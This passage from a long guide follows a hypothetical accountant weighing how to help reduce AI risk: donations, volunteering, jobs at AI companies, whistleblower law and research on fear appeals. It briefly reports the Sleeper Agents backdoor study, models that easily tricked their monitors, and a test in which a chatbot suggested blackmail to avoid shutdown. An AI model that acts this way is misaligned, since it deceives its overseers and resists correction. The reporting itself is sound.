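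When Anna writes down how humanity avoids catastrophe, "people become aware" is too vague because it leaves out what those people then do. In 80,000 Hours' *Luke Muehlhauser on the most important AI safety work nobody is doing*, Luisa Rodriguez considers four ways to slow AI down: safety checkpoints for models that can hack or work unsupervised, limits on computing power, a ban on using AI to create more powerful AI, and a complete pause. Each needs different people, such as testers for the checkpoints and people who understand the chip trade for the limits on computing power. Anna writes, "Governments agree to slow down after a bad accident, and inspectors can tell whether everyone is complying." So she wants either to prepare politicians to act or to help train the inspectors.

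She immediately rules out part-time work for a friend's start-up, which wants help making its AI agents more reliable. The work might make the agents a little safer, but it would certainly make them more useful and more widely used.

### A ban, or everything that helps

Yudkowsky and Soares think only a global halt would save humanity. MIRI therefore wants governments to install an "off-switch", meaning the agreements, policies and physical infrastructure needed to shut down dangerous AI projects. The philosopher William MacAskill disagrees. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he describes a view in which the risk of an AI takeover is high but not extremely high, perhaps 1% to 40%. He favours an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach because many technical and political measures would each help a bit.

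| | If only a ban helps | If many measures help a little |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Low priority, except where it makes a ban enforceable | High priority, including ways to contain AI that nobody can trust |
| Policy | A treaty, and the means to shut projects down | Also safety tests, incident reports, better security and the option to slow down later |
| Advocacy | Ask for the ban by name | Ask for whatever the listener could deliver |
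| Donations | Groups that campaign for a ban | Several kinds of group, wherever the next dollar does most |

The size of p(doom) hardly affects the choice between campaigning for a ban and working on more modest measures. Suppose five modest measures would each remove a tenth of whatever risk remained. Together they would cut the risk by 41% (1 − 0.9^5). If a ban would remove the whole risk, but a campaign for one has a 5% chance of succeeding, the campaign cuts the risk by 5% on average. The modest measures therefore cut it about eight times as much, whether Anna puts the risk at 2% or 95%. The campaign does better only if each measure removes about 1% or less of the remaining risk, or if the campaign's chance of success is much higher than 5%.

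So the two camps disagree mainly about whether partial measures work. People with a very high p(doom) usually have it because they expect such measures to fail, which is why risk estimates and strategies tend to go together. MacAskill grants that someone could put the risk at 10% and still think only a global moratorium would lower it, but he knows nobody who holds that view.

A supporter of a ban replied to him that the "easier wins" aren't wins, because they wouldn't bring the risk below 50%, let alone to a comfortable 0.1%. The supporter has a point even on more hopeful assumptions. If the five measures worked as well as in the example, they would cut Anna's 12% to about 7%, which is still an appalling chance of catastrophe.

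MacAskill worries that the call for a ban may do harm. People might neglect easier measures or become defeatist, since a ban lasting decades looks unlikely. They might also support putting all AI development under one roof, which could make it easier for a few people to seize power. He recalls trying to interest someone in AI safety who could have doubled philanthropic spending on it. This person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, believed that would never happen, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guesses that an article by Yudkowsky was partly to blame. This is only one anecdote, and he says he doesn't know whether the campaign for a ban does more good than harm.

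Those who favour many approaches don't all want the same things either. MacAskill wants the option to slow AI down once it starts improving itself, but he leans towards thinking that faster progress now is mildly good, because it would alert the public sooner and bring the dangerous period forward to a time when scarcer computing power would limit a runaway. He says he keeps changing his mind about this. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander observes that each camp also happens to believe its own message is better public relations, so Anna has reason to be wary if she believes the same of hers.

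MIRI is open to a wider range of work than the left-hand column of the table suggests. It ranks research on controlling superintelligence low because it expects the research to fail, but it strongly supports Chris Olah's team at Anthropic, which studies the inner workings of AI models. It also lists human enhancement as a long shot, in the hope that smarter researchers could solve the problem.

### Three guides of different ages

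In late 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote its advice for people who can't change jobs. Part of MIRI's page dates from October 2024, and it still uses a name that Britain's AI Security Institute dropped in 2025. Joe Rogero, a former oil and gas engineer who works at MIRI, wrote a personal guide in about 2025.

MIRI, 80,000 Hours and Rogero all tell the reader to start by talking candidly to other people about the danger, but they disagree about whom to talk to. MIRI prefers to reach many people at once, and suggests that a podcast with hundreds of listeners may be a better use of time than a private conversation. 80,000 Hours puts friends, family and colleagues first, because people judge which views are sensible by listening to those they trust. Rogero also thinks talking in person is best. The two approaches may suit different readers. Anna has no podcast, but forty accountants already trust her,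 so talking to them may be the better choice for her.

They also differ about what to ask for. MIRI wants work that leads towards the off-switch. 80,000 Hours tells readers to raise whichever policies they find compelling, and gives pacing as an example. Rogero doubts that anyone starting a career in alignment research (the attempt to give AI the goals its makers intend) will have time to achieve much, so he steers technical people towards the tools governments would need.

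The advice to talk still holds, but lists of employers and charities go out of date quickly, as do remarks about politics. Rogero wrote that few politicians had taken a firm position on AI. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an exit poll after that month's elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Anna should also remember that MIRI asks its readers for donations and that 80,000 Hours exists to persuade people to change careers.

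*Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* has suggestions for people who can change careers. Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, says the field also needs specialists such as lawyers, economists and historians. He suggests asking people at an organisation how you might help with your skills, and what you could do in the next three months to become the best candidate. He also recommends applying widely and completing a real piece of work to show employers. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky warns against rushing into a job that suits you only moderately well, and against thinking that this is "time to be a hero". But Rogero, who spent about eight years in his old career, mainly regrets that he put off leaving it because he had underestimated his own strengths.

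### Ten hours a week and $5,000 a year

Anna compares three ways to spend the next six years.

- **Paid work.** She keeps books for small firms in the evenings and gives what she earns, plus her $5,000 a year, to an organisation working on AI risk.
- **Volunteering.** She spends her ten hours with a local group that lobbies politicians, and still gives the $5,000.
- **Retraining.** She spends the first year's hours and money on courses and a portfolio project, then applies for jobs in the field.

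As a common unit she uses an hour of work by an experienced professional at one of these organisations. She could convert the hours into microdooms, but she would be multiplying all three results by the same guess, which wouldn't change their order. She assumes that:

- Ten hours a week makes 500 hours a year.
- A professional's hour costs $100, including overheads, so a $100 donation buys one.
- Bookkeeping pays $30 an hour after tax.
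- A volunteer's hour is worth a quarter of a professional's, because volunteers need training and supervision.
- Retraining has a 10% chance of getting her a job, in which she would work 1,500 hours a year for five years and give up her donations and volunteering.
- Only 30% of those hours would be a gain, because the employer would otherwise have hired somebody nearly as good.
- If she gets no job, she spends the remaining five years on the better of the other two options.

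Paid work lets her give $20,000 a year, which buys 200 hours, or 1,200 over six years. If she volunteers, her work is worth 125 hours a year and her donation buys another 50, for a total of 1,050 hours over six years. Retraining has a 10% chance of success, which would yield 2,250 hours. If it fails, she does five years of paid work, worth 1,000 hours. On average, retraining yields 1,125 hours (0.1 × 2,250 + 0.9 × 1,000).

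Then she changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Paid work | Volunteering | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 1,050 | 1,125 |
| A volunteer's hour is worth a third of a professional's | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,200 |
| A professional's hour costs $200 | 600 | 900 | 900 |
| The chance of a job is 20% | 1,200 | 1,050 | 1,250 |
| Half of her hours in the job are a gain | 1,200 | 1,050 | 1,275 |
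| Only the next three years matter | 600 | 525 | 450 |

Small changes to the estimates can put any of the three options first, so Anna shouldn't sign up for six years of evening bookkeeping just because 1,200 is more than 1,125. The calculation still helps her identify what to find out: how much a volunteer achieves, what a donation buys, and how she compares with other candidates.

The value of a volunteer's hour probably depends on how she spends it. 80,000 Hours argues that insiders and professionals can't replace ordinary people online, because they are too few and the point is to show what ordinary people think. By that argument, an hour Anna spends giving her own opinion may be worth more than a professional's. Her four-hundredth hour of the year, perhaps spent tidying a mailing list, is worth much less. She should spend the first few hours on her own letters and conversations, whatever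 she does with the rest.

Money may also buy less than she assumes. Todd encourages donations and gives the example of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It has about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter. A donation can pay for more staff if an organisation is short of money, but may go unspent if it can't find the right people. Anna can ask an organisation what it would do with another $20,000, and what it failed to do last year for lack of money.

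The last row of the table matters to anyone who expects superintelligence soon. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd suggests asking when your impact will peak, rather than when superintelligence will arrive, under different assumptions about AI progress. He thinks there is time to prepare unless progress is extremely fast. On Anna's figures, retraining comes last if only three years count, so someone who is sure they have only three years would do better to use the skills they have than to take courses.

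Anna decides to volunteer for a month, which takes 40 of her 500 hours. That month she also sends Todd's questions to five people who hire for jobs she might do. If they say they badly need accountants, she can raise her 10%. She puts a review in her diary for 1 March.

### Whether joining an AI company helps

AI companies hire accountants too, and they pay better than hospitals. People worried about AI disagree more about these jobs than about any others.

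In an interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argues for joining a leading AI company. He says such a company can develop cheap safety measures that others may copy, try out policies that governments could later require, and gather evidence about what advanced AI can do. He also rejects the common idea that all the companies would like to slow down but feel forced to race. If he is right, rivals wouldn't follow a careful company that dropped out, but would welcome their better chance of winning.

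The case against is that even a careful company adds a strong competitor to the race. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin listed reasons to doubt Anthropic, including its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Another was a revised safety policy that dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, such as delaying a model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi agrees that these were costly but thinks other considerations forced some of them. He concludes that Anthropic looks great to people who think its methods can solve the problems, though with difficulty, but that the outlook is grim whichever company leads if the problems are much harder than that.

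Whether Anna should work at an AI company therefore depends partly on how she thinks humanity can avoid catastrophe. If that requires companies to develop safety methods in time, somebody has to work there and develop them. She would need a special justification for joining a company if she thinks the companies have to be stopped.

Carlsmith, who devised the six-step estimate, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was leaving a grant-making foundation to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He thinks AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and the best plan he knows of is to get lucky or have AI systems solve the problem.

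He joined anyway because he thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He adds that the company's overall effect isn't decisive, since a particular job can do good even at a harmful company. That is plausible for somebody who tests safety measures. Similarly, a researcher who makes models more capable may do harm at a fairly good company. But as an accountant, Anna would help the company do more of whatever it does, so its overall effect is close to decisive for her.

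People often justify these jobs by saying that somebody worse would otherwise take them. That may be true, but the same argument applies to the good a person does as well as the harm. If the next candidate for a safety job would be 90% as good, taking it adds only the remaining 10%. An employee can't consistently count all of her good work while excusing the harm by saying somebody else would have done it.

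Carlsmith answers several other objections:

- **Speech.** A company may restrict what its staff publish. He agreed before joining that Anthropic would have to approve only his writing about his work there, and that he could otherwise write freely in his own name. He admits that social pressure and sheer busyness may still keep him quiet.
- **Judgement.** Colleagues influence one another's opinions. He had published his main views before he joined and means to keep talking to people who disagree, but he won't promise never to change his mind.
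- **Endorsement.** His joining might lead people to trust the company too much. He wrote the essay partly to explain how limited his endorsement is.
- **Talent.** Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, which may encourage groupthink and leave other organisations short. He has no real answer to this and accepts that he is making it worse.

Shares in a company also give their owner a reason to want it to succeed. Carlsmith plans to live so that he could comfortably leave the company or see his shares lose their value. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one reader wanted him in particular to have as few financial interests as possible, because the public may one day need his judgement. A reply suggested that a warning can be more credible if it goes against the speaker's financial interest, but someone also objected that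 this counts for little with people outside the company. Refusing the shares seems better for somebody whose job is to judge whether a model is safe, because outsiders can't easily tell which way the money influences that person's judgement.

### Staying, speaking, signing, leaving

Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, where in 2024 he set up a team that tries to prove that the company's own safety methods don't work (Exame, *Ele foi contratado para achar falhas no Claude*, 2026). In the team's best-known study, "Sleeper Agents", researchers trained models to misbehave in certain circumstances and found that standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. This is a strong example of useful work inside a company, because few outsiders had the same access to its models and methods. Some safety researchers doubt that such a team can challenge the company's basic beliefs, above all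 the belief that it should be building more capable models.

Hubinger also spoke out while staying at Anthropic, when he backed Coxon and admitted that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence. His position inside the company gave his words extra weight. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’* reports that his colleague Samuel Marks, who also stayed, blamed commercial incentives and less careful competitors for keeping companies in the race. Marks, speaking only for himself, said current methods can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Employees who speak out and stay can do so again as they learn more.

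Calling the whole industry dangerous is probably safer than calling your employer's next product dangerous. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive at OpenAI who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said her objections had nothing to do with it and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue that this uncertainty itself sends a message to everyone still inside.

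The more employees sign an open letter, the harder it is for a company to single one out. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. More than 1,100 employees signed the July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Because signing with so many others is safer, each signature reveals less about how strongly the person feels. But the letter showed that the wish for tools to slow AI down went well beyond a few dissidents. For an employee who agrees with the text and wants to keep her job, signing is a low-risk first step.

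Joe Benton and Josh Engels left for another job on the same problem. Hubinger had managed Benton on Anthropic's safety team. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on. Benton thinks that merely holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win, and that the technical means are within reach. Political will is still missing, and so is legal protection, because companies that agreed to restrain themselves together could face antitrust liability.

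Benton doubts that the political will can develop while outsiders can't see what happens inside frontier AI companies. A company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. So he was joining METR to work on independent checks. He wants companies to disclose how close they are to AI that improves itself, report accidents and near-misses, and let outsiders verify that they meet minimum safety standards.

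Engels also left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team for METR, and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Indian Express's *‘We need more time’* (2026) reports that he liked his old job but saw "a terrifying chance" of immense harm within five years. He plans to study how bad goals arise in training and whether researchers are on track to solve the problem.

An evaluator outside the companies can learn a good deal. METR led an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack and, with Redwood Research, reviewed more than 1,300 records of the agents' work. 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant* describes the findings of David Rein, a tester placed inside Anthropic, who found that AI models could easily trick the systems meant to monitor them. He also found that the models were very bad at key parts of the process, so they couldn't yet do serious damage. But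 evaluators mostly see what a company agrees to show them, so it matters that some worried people stay inside the companies, especially where access depends heavily on goodwill.

An employee choosing between these options can ask what she has changed in the past year. If she can name a decision that went differently because of her, or research she couldn't have done elsewhere, she has a good reason to stay. If her best answer is that she'll have influence when the critical moment comes, she should be more doubtful, because she could say that every year until it was too late. Someone whose work makes models more capable needs a stronger reason to stay than someone who tests them. An employee can resign in public only once, and her inside knowledge slowly goes out of date after she leaves.

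### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, so they were little use to the signatories of the 2024 letter, who feared risks that weren't illegal yet. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Sayidali and colleagues put the shares he risked losing at nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the story.

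California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a possible incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, in specified ways, including AI escaping its developer's control. The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company.

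The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out most engineers and would leave out Anna if she joined the finance department. It applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not to posts on X or conversations with journalists. Other Californian employees can use the state's general whistleblower law if they report something illegal.

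**US federal law** has no equivalent for AI. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers government employees, and other laws protect people who report that a company has misled its investors. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that would fill part of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to the public. Grassley tried to rush it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, somebody will have to reintroduce it.

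**The European Union** extended its general whistleblower directive to breaches of its AI Act in August 2026. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can go to the authorities without telling the company first, and they can go public if nobody acts on a report within a set time or if they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent or obvious danger. The AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, so an employee who reports that a company has ignored such a risk may well be reporting a breach. But the directive protects her only if she reports a breach of European law or has reasonable grounds to suspect one, and someone working for an American company in San Francisco can't count on a European court to protect her job.

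None of these laws would clearly have helped Coxon. He worked on pretraining rather than risk assessment, published his warning on X, and objected to a race that everybody knew about. Even Grassley's bill requires a specific danger or violation. An employee with evidence that her company hid a dangerous test result is in a much better legal position than one who thinks the whole enterprise is reckless, although the second employee may be warning of a greater danger.

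Anyone at an AI company who might one day speak out should prepare early. She should find out what she has signed and when her shares vest, and consult her own lawyer before copying any document or contacting a journalist. She can also write down now what would make her leave, and give a copy to a friend outside the company. Carlsmith did something similar in public when he wrote that he would have a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing what he wanted. Spending well under her salary also helps, because someone who needs next month's pay can't easily resign.

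## Talking about the risk so that people act

MIRI, 80,000 Hours and Joe Rogero all told Anna to start by talking about the danger. The forty accountants in her group chat trust her, and she wants some of them to act, not just worry. Psychologists have studied for decades how frightening messages affect behaviour, mostly with warnings about disease, smoking and accidents.

### Threat and efficacy

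In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model, one of the main theories of how people respond to warnings. In this model, someone who hears a warning first judges how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. She ignores the warning if the threat seems trivial, but otherwise she considers whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy).

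People who feel threatened try to control the danger if they also feel able to act, for instance by getting vaccinated. If they feel helpless, they try to control their fear instead. They may deny or avoid the message, according to *From Emotion to Expression* (2026). If Witte is right, a warning without a remedy can be worse than no warning, which gives the charge of doomerism some psychological support.

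Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) pooled earlier experiments and largely supported the model. Strong fear with high efficacy changed behaviour most, and strong fear with low efficacy produced the most defensive responses. The effects were modest. Statements that the remedy works had an effect on behaviour of d = 0.26, and statements that the reader could manage it had an effect of d = 0.25, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. At a d of 0.26, the average person who got the statement scores higher than about 60% of those who didn't.

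PsyPost's *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* (2015) reports that a 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled a much larger set, with 127 articles and more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages generally worked, and they worked better when they recommended a single act rather than a habit. Strongly frightening messages that included a statement of efficacy beat mildly frightening ones by an effect size of 0.43, averaged over attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Fear without such a statement seems to do less good, but the results didn't support the prediction that it backfires.

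In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) found that frightening messages worked better if they explained that the recommended action was effective. Telling people that they could take the action made no measurable difference across the 158 comparisons, which covered 19,736 people, although under Witte's theory people need to believe both.

Confidence may still matter. Bigsby and Albarracín also cite a 2014 meta-analysis of attempts to make people take a risk seriously. The effect was 0.38 when these attempts also raised people's belief in the remedy, and 0.98 when they raised people's belief in both the remedy and themselves, though each figure rests on only seven or eight studies. Perhaps telling people "you can do it" rarely convinces them.

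All these averages rely heavily on what people said they intended to do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and in that study a frightening flipchart did no better than a calm one.

### What carries over to AI

A tetanus injection protects the person who has it, whatever the neighbours do. Nobody can protect themselves from superintelligence that way, so Anna has a problem that the author of a vaccine leaflet doesn't have. Going by the experiments, she should tell people that the remedy works. But by her own estimate, one letter has only a tiny chance of deciding whether a bill passes, so she can't honestly tell the accountants that ringing the office will save their children.

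She can truthfully make a smaller promise, such as that the office counts calls about AI. That is much weaker than the promise in a vaccine leaflet, so she should expect a weaker effect. The finding about single acts is easier to use, because she can ask people to make a phone call instead of asking them to "stay engaged with AI policy."

Climate change is a closer comparison, since nobody can solve that alone either. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven short interventions proposed by experts. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration* describes the data, which 258 researchers collected from more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policy, willingness to share information on social media, and work on a tedious screen task that paid for planting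 real trees.

Gloomy messages raised sharing the most, by about 12%. But none of the eleven interventions got people to do more of the tedious task, and several made them do less. Even the best interventions raised belief and policy support by only 2% to 3%. These interventions made climate change feel closer to home or had people write a letter to a member of a future generation.

Sharing a message takes a click, while getting trees planted took minutes of boring work on a screen. So if the accountants forward Anna's message to everyone they know, that doesn't show they will do anything harder. The screen task is an odd measure, though, because someone who is ready to lobby for a carbon tax may still not want to stare at numbers. In a later contest, described in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, the popular method of showing people their own carbon footprints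 didn't change their behaviour.

### Tests of messages about AI

Researchers have only recently begun to test warnings about AI, and most of their studies measure opinions. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI system to write a "what if" story set in their own lives, which made distant policy risks feel close. But each experiment compared the system with only one ready-made story. A personal story can also distract from the political point. If Anna describes a cyberattack by AI agents that stops her hospital's payroll, her colleagues may ask for better backups rather than better laws.

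Campaigners often describe AI in human terms, as something that wants to escape or schemes against its makers. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asked people about AI before and after they read passages with more or less of this language. The language had at most a modest immediate effect on their views, including on whether they thought humans might lose control of AI. Repeated exposure might have a larger effect, but Anna loses little persuasive force by using plainer words.

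A longer argument can change estimates a lot. In March 2026 Harvard hosted a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Of the people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

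The audience had chosen to come and was already far more worried than the public. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether anyone acted afterwards. The split between newcomers and experts could mean that newcomers had the most to learn, or that they were the least able to spot weak arguments.

In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, asked for money to test people's willingness to act. In March 2026 it published a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults each read about one of several harms from AI. Damage to the environment made people most willing to act. On an index that set its score at 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction came last with 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

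Willingness to act was correlated with anger but not with anxiety. This is only a correlation, and it's no reason for Anna to make people angry. Oddly, reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. Research on risk communication summarised in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) may explain this. It suggests that a warning becomes useful when it fits people's understanding of how the hazard arises, and most people can picture how a weapon kills but not how a chatbot company could cause human extinction.

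An earlier American test, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), showed 1,063 people sets of four messages and asked which was most compelling and which was least. The 18 messages covered six themes. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

A message can win this contest without persuading anyone, because people only compared it with three others. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, since many thought retraining was their own responsibility. That may be why jobs did less well in the British trial, which asked about action. In two large experiments, chatbots that tried to persuade people raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but their effects on attitudes did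 not correlate with their effects on behaviour.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work in advocacy and campaigning, attribute their result to three psychological barriers: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unrelated to their own experience. The evidence for the first barrier is weaker than it looks, because Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce the best-known effect of the theory behind it. In November 2025, ten months before the uproar over Jacob Coxon's warning, the team also argued that three years of warnings about extinction had produced no mass mobilisation.

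A story about a single victim may help people imagine the danger. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports that, of several stories, readers found the one about an identifiable person killed by an AI-designed nerve agent most compelling. It was also the only story about something that hadn't happened. Anna could use a similar one if she made clear that it was invented.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

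*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes and disputes an editorial in the journal Nature from the same year that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A writer for Arc Digital made a similar complaint in October 2026, accepting that existential risk deserves some attention but calling apocalyptic fantasies "a useful distraction" for anyone who opposes proven ways of regulating technology.

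Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such warnings distract individuals. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This suggests that people can become more concerned about one danger without becoming less concerned about others.

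Critics can reply that their claim was about institutions, not individuals. Parliamentary committees have limited time, foundations have limited money, and newspapers have limited space on the front page. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented social, political and environmental harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers their argument alongside Hoes and Gilardi's result and concludes that the experiments don't settle what happens to agendas, funding or regulators' attention.

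So far, institutional evidence gives little support to the claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the claim premise by premise and finds it largely unsupported, partly because policy attention to present harms held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread. That doesn't show how much attention those harms would have received without that talk. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects instead to the large sums going to the rival camps. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*) that this money has polarised policymakers when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

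Anna can talk to her friends about both kinds of harm. Officials have limited time, so when she asks one for something, she has a reason to favour measures that help with both, such as independent testing of AI systems for discrimination and for attempts to escape control.

### What to say first

Nate Soares argued in a 2025 essay, "A case for courage", that people who fear extinction should say so plainly and without embarrassment, even if they work in policy, because listeners will treat the belief as shameful if the speaker does. MIRI also asks for candour, and for curiosity about what the other person thinks. ControlAI puts extinction at the centre of its campaign. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded Palisade Research, tells strangers in bars and airports that he researches AI and thinks "we might all die". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he told a crowd of content creators in Berkeley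 that these strangers are usually happy to talk.

Others would begin with harms people already feel. They point out that about 300 people joined PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, so the numbers aren't comparable. The residents were also trying to stop a building, which a local authority can do.

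Britain's Online Safety Act is a better example. Public anger about Instagram's part in the death of Molly Russell, a teenage girl, helped produce a law that covers much more than the content she saw. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that climate campaigners similarly used traffic pollution to make a global problem tangible. On this view, an accountant who first worries about her children's chatbots may come to understand why nobody can make such systems fully reliable.

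But people who join a campaign over other concerns may not come to care about extinction. A PauseAI organiser once hoped they would, just as people who give up meat for the environment often come to care about animals. The organiser shared the campaign's material in a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, got no response, and now thinks all the campaign's messaging should lead with extinction. One failed recruiting effort proves little, but Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, sees a similar problem on a larger scale. Most public support for regulating AI doesn't come from arguments about safety, so a movement built on it would be hard to steer. Someone who fears for her job might want retraining or a tax on AI companies, and a government could adopt either without making superintelligence any safer.

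Most Americans already think human extinction is possible. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and thought that preventing it deserved far more resources. But people said the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing it became society's top priority. Anna's 10% is below that threshold, but she doesn't need people to make this their top priority.

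The experiments give her a reason not to open with the word "extinction" when she addresses strangers who will read only one sentence. They are much weaker evidence about conversations with people who trust her and can ask questions. At Harvard, where the audience listened for a whole event, the blunt version worked well on newcomers. She can honestly begin with jobs or children if she really cares about them and explains her main worry in the same conversation. If she hides that worry until people have joined a campaign, they will be right to feel tricked. Her colleagues would also notice if she suddenly pretended to care about an issue such as data-centre water bills.

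### Paid messengers

Campaigners can also pay people the public already trusts. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 got just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their work was about AI's effects on society.

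A video can get many views and lead to little action. Suppose all 1.8 million views of the SciShow episode came from different Americans, and one in a thousand called their representative. Each of the 435 members of the House would get about four of those 1,800 calls. If five of Anna's accountants share her representative and call, that office will get slightly more calls from her group chat than from the video. But the video also reaches people who don't know anyone like Anna, and they may mention it to others.

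A sponsored video isn't dishonest if the sponsor is obvious and the content is accurate, and the companies' allies spend heavily on their own political campaigns. But viewers also care what the presenter thinks. Hank Green, who made the sponsored episode, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". He had also interviewed people on several sides without payment, and wanted viewers to hear a range of views. Still, a viewer who took the episode as Green's own warning would have been mistaken, and he could have prevented this by stating his view in one sentence.

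Titles are a bigger problem. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. After it flopped, he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video got 10 million views. The detail was real, but far more people see a title than watch the video, and many of them won't learn that the chatbot's behavior occurred in a test. ControlAI paid for a video called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The title contains everything Witte's theory recommends: a deadly threat, an effective remedy and very little effort. But it exaggerates what anyone can achieve in 17 seconds.

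Such exaggeration is tempting because a click is easy to count and lost trust isn't. MIRI expects manipulation to backfire, and in this case opponents are already looking for examples. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. A campaign that names its sponsors, lets its presenters disagree and writes titles that are true on their own gives him less to work with. (Whether apocalyptic language also leads to violence is a separate matter.)

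### One warning, rewritten

Anna first drafts this message for her group chat:

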